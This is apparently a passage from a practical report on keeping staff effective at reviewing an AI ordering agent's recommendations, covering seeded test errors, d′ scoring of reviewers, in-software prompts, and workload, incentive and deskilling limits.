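| Lowest quarter of managers | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | +5.5 |
| Third quarter | No clear change |
| Highest quarter | −4.7 |

Part of this pattern may be chance, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average next time. Zara also made each change for all managers at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to compare against the managers of Zara's own shops, who had helped to improve the screen. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't show that managers got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

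IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) advises companies to explain counterintuitive recommendations and to show what each alternative is expected to earn. The distributor could send the buyer a monthly report that compares each override with the agent's recommendation. In May the buyer would learn that ordering 1,000 hoses instead of 600 earned £2,400 more. The report should also list overrides that lost money and wrong recommendations that the buyer accepted, because listing only successful overrides would encourage the buyer to override more often.

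### Seeded errors in normal work

People who do well in a training room may still miss errors on a busy afternoon, and any extra care they take after a visible failure may fade quickly. Seeded errors, which are planted deliberately in the agent's recommendations, test staff during normal work. Airports do something similar, using software to add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. None of the training studies above tested this method on people who oversee AI agents, so the distributor should treat it as a trial worth running.

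The software tests buyers by changing one detail in a correct order, such as the delivery status or the number of units in a pack, and showing them the order among real ones. If the buyer approves it, the software stops the order before it reaches the supplier and explains the mistake. It also has to label the order as a test in the audit trail and keep it out of the agent's notes, or the agent may treat it as a real order when planning. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

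Seeded errors also take up review time. The buyer can make about four half-hour checks a day, so one seeded error a day could use a quarter of that time. One every two days would be easier to fit in, but collecting 20 results would then take 40 working days.

Training should start with mistakes from the agent's profile, then add some that aren't in it. A buyer who has learned to look for cancelled deliveries may find them all and still miss a pack of ten recorded as a single hose.

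### How to score reviewers

Suppose two reviewers, Asha and Ben, each look at the same 100 recommendations, 20 of which contain errors planted on purpose. They can flag each recommendation or let it pass.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations flagged, out of 80 | 8 | 32 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.8 | 1.1 |

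The hit rate is the share of errors that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations they flag. Ben has the better hit rate, but the hit rate alone is misleading because a reviewer who flagged everything would score 100%. The total number of right answers is also misleading. Asha gets 86 of the 100 right and Ben gets 64, but someone who approved everything without looking would get 80.

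Discrimination measures how well a reviewer tells errors from correct recommendations, however willing they are to flag things. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people recognise faint signals. The formula is

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0. For Asha, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.8. For Ben, 0.84 − (−0.25) is about 1.1. Someone who flags at random has a d′ of 0. The formula breaks down at 0% and 100%, so scorers usually add half to each count of flags and one to each total before they work out the rates.

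The two reviewers need different help. Asha is good at telling errors from correct recommendations, but she flags cautiously. If she flagged enough to catch 80% of the errors, as Ben does, the formula predicts about 13 false alarms, compared with his 32. Her manager can simply ask her to flag more. Ben would gain little from flagging less, because at Asha's false alarm rate he would catch only eight or nine of the 20 errors. He needs more practice in finding the record that settles the question.

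Until then, which of them is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this test, Ben catches two more errors than Asha but raises 24 more false alarms, so he is the better reviewer only if a missed error does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. Errors are rarer in real work, which favours Asha. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, Ben would catch about five more errors than Asha in every 1,000 recommendations and raise 285 more false alarms. A missed error would then have to do more than 57 times as much harm as a false alarm for Ben to be the better reviewer.

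The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose each flag leads to a £10 check that always shows whether the recommendation is right. Ben's 290 extra flags then cost £2,900 and catch five more errors, or £580 per error. That is worth paying if a missed error costs £2,400, but not if it costs £200. At half an hour each, the checks would also take 145 hours, which the distributor may not have. If the reviewer instead overrides the agent immediately after a flag, each false alarm discards a good recommendation, and Asha is a much better choice than Ben.

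A test with 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of someone's hit rate. Someone who finds 14 could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so the gap between Asha's 14 and Ben's 16 may be luck. The gap between eight and 32 false alarms is far too large to be luck.

Experienced staff need scoring too, because the distributor's best buyer may not be the best at reviewing the agent's recommendations. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that teams' skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using AI advice, and that middling teams struck the best balance between relying on it too much and too little.

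### Prompts at the point of work

Training works only if people remember it when they decide, so an alternative is to build the help into the software. In an interview with MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, one of the researchers behind the true-or-false experiment with GPT-4o said that training people to combine an AI's probabilities with their own information is "a hard task", and that developers could instead design AI tools around the mistakes people make. One such mistake is forgetting that their own information overlaps with the AI's, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence.

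Software can prompt the buyer in several ways:

| Prompt | Hose order |
|---|---|
| Decide first | "How many hoses do you expect to order?" appears before the agent's number |
| Point to the problem | "This order relies on a delivery with no confirmed date" |
| Recommend an action | "Change this order to 1,000" |
| Adapt to the user | A new buyer sees the full calculation, and an experienced one sees only the inputs |

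Researchers call the first kind a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can agree. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people over-relied on an AI less when they were asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions it had low confidence in. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who worked on smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same over-reliance. The ordering software could ask the buyer how many hoses the delivery record shows before it displays the 600.

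Deciding first can make people stick to their own answer. Participants in the Delft experiment always judged the review before they saw the AI's verdict, and when the AI disagreed they kept their answer about 70% of the time, although the AI was more accurate. No group saw the verdict first, so the experiment can't show whether the order caused this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on AI-written plans and drafts, and found no significant differences in how often people doubted error-free work. The group with no prompt doubted it most often, so there was no sign that the prompts caused needless doubt.

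INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a chess experiment comparing prompts that point to a problem with prompts that recommend an action. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, played full games. At critical moments, the software revealed the best move in some games, pointed out only that the moment was critical in others, and gave no help in the rest.

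Telling players the move and telling them only that the moment was critical both worked better than no help. Players who were told the move played best at that moment, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect, because players were in a position they hadn't worked out for themselves. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals. Players told only that the moment was critical improved less at once, but they also played better in the moves that followed.

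*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), another chess study, points out that the best move is chosen assuming perfect play afterwards. A person who can't continue the plan may do better with a weaker move that they understand. A buyer who accepts "change this order to 1,000" has the right number of hoses, but may not see that the sprinkler order has the same fault. The message about an unconfirmed delivery gives the buyer something to look for in other orders.

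How much these alerts help depends on the user's skill. They gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while novices gained less. Training and alerts therefore work best together, because training teaches buyers what to look for once an alert has shown them where to look. INSEAD Knowledge adds that a direct instruction is better when there is no time to think, as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

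People also sometimes miss problems that an automated aid did not flag, which *Trusting the Tool* calls errors of omission. The chess software flagged critical moments very accurately, but an alert for unconfirmed deliveries won't appear when a colleague has entered the wrong pack size. Some of the seeded errors should therefore come without an alert.

The last kind of prompt varies with the person and the case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that chose how much help to give. For example, it could show a recommendation with reasons, only the reasons, or nothing. To train it, they gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help with picking exercise plans for fictional patients. The program learned from these records which kind worked best, given how certain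 the AI was and how much each person enjoyed demanding thinking.

In two further experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants whose help was chosen to maximise accuracy did significantly better than those who got any other type of support. Harvard's engineering school reports that people and AI together often did better than either alone. But when the program tried to improve people's own skill, it succeeded only in the first experiment, and only for people who were less fond of demanding thinking. Those people were also unlikely to ask for help when it was optional, so the staff who most need an "Explain this order" button may not use it.

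### What training cannot fix

Training doesn't give staff more time to review an agent's recommendations. If the agent proposes 80 orders a day, even a well-trained buyer will have to leave about two surprising ones unchecked.

Overloaded people fall back on whatever is easiest for them. At Zara, managers' workload affected how often they overrode the pricing program, regardless of whether its prices were right. Each extra price category that managers of Zara's own shops had to set made them about 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the program, usually in favour of their old habit. Each extra category made franchise managers about 1.5 points less likely to override it, apparently because they left more of the work to the program.

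Bonuses can also discourage staff from doing the checks they were trained to do. Suppose the distributor pays the buyer 50p for each order processed, and a typical order takes three minutes. A half-hour check takes as long as ten orders, so the buyer loses £5. On a surprising hose order, that check saves the distributor about £464 on average, but the buyer gets none of it. The distributor could stop paying for speed, or at least count time spent on checks as productive.

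If buyers are blamed for every wrong order they approve but never for a right one they reject, their safest course is to override the agent often. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides can harm results when managers face pressure from others or have the wrong incentives. Good incentives may not be enough, since Zara's managers overrode the program even though their pay rose with revenue.

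Staff also need the authority to act on what they find. A buyer who discovers that the nightly list omits cancellations may be able to correct one order but not to pause the agent, which will keep making the same mistake in others. If only a manager can pause it, and that manager is away until Monday, the buyer's training won't prevent more mistakes over the weekend.

The hardest problem is that working with an agent can weaken the skills staff need to judge it. *Human-AI collaboration*, by the economist Jason Collins, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved their skills. Dell'Acqua called the first reaction "falling asleep at the wheel". If the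 same happens with agents, staff will find it harder to catch an agent's remaining errors as the agent improves.

Staff need to do more than read an agent's explanations to keep the skill. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given recommendations with explanations didn't seem to learn from them, though they could become more confident in their own ability. People can also learn an AI's mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the critical samples after it stopped advising them, compared with 6% of people who had never used it. A new buyer who learns to order by watching the agent could copy its mistake of subtracting every delivery on the nightly list.

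To keep the skill, the buyer can work out a few orders each week from the stock count, the delivery records and past sales before seeing the agent's number. Every few months, the distributor can test buyers without the agent on orders that have known answers. If a buyer's results get worse, or they start to count cancelled deliveries as the agent did, they need to work out more orders by hand.
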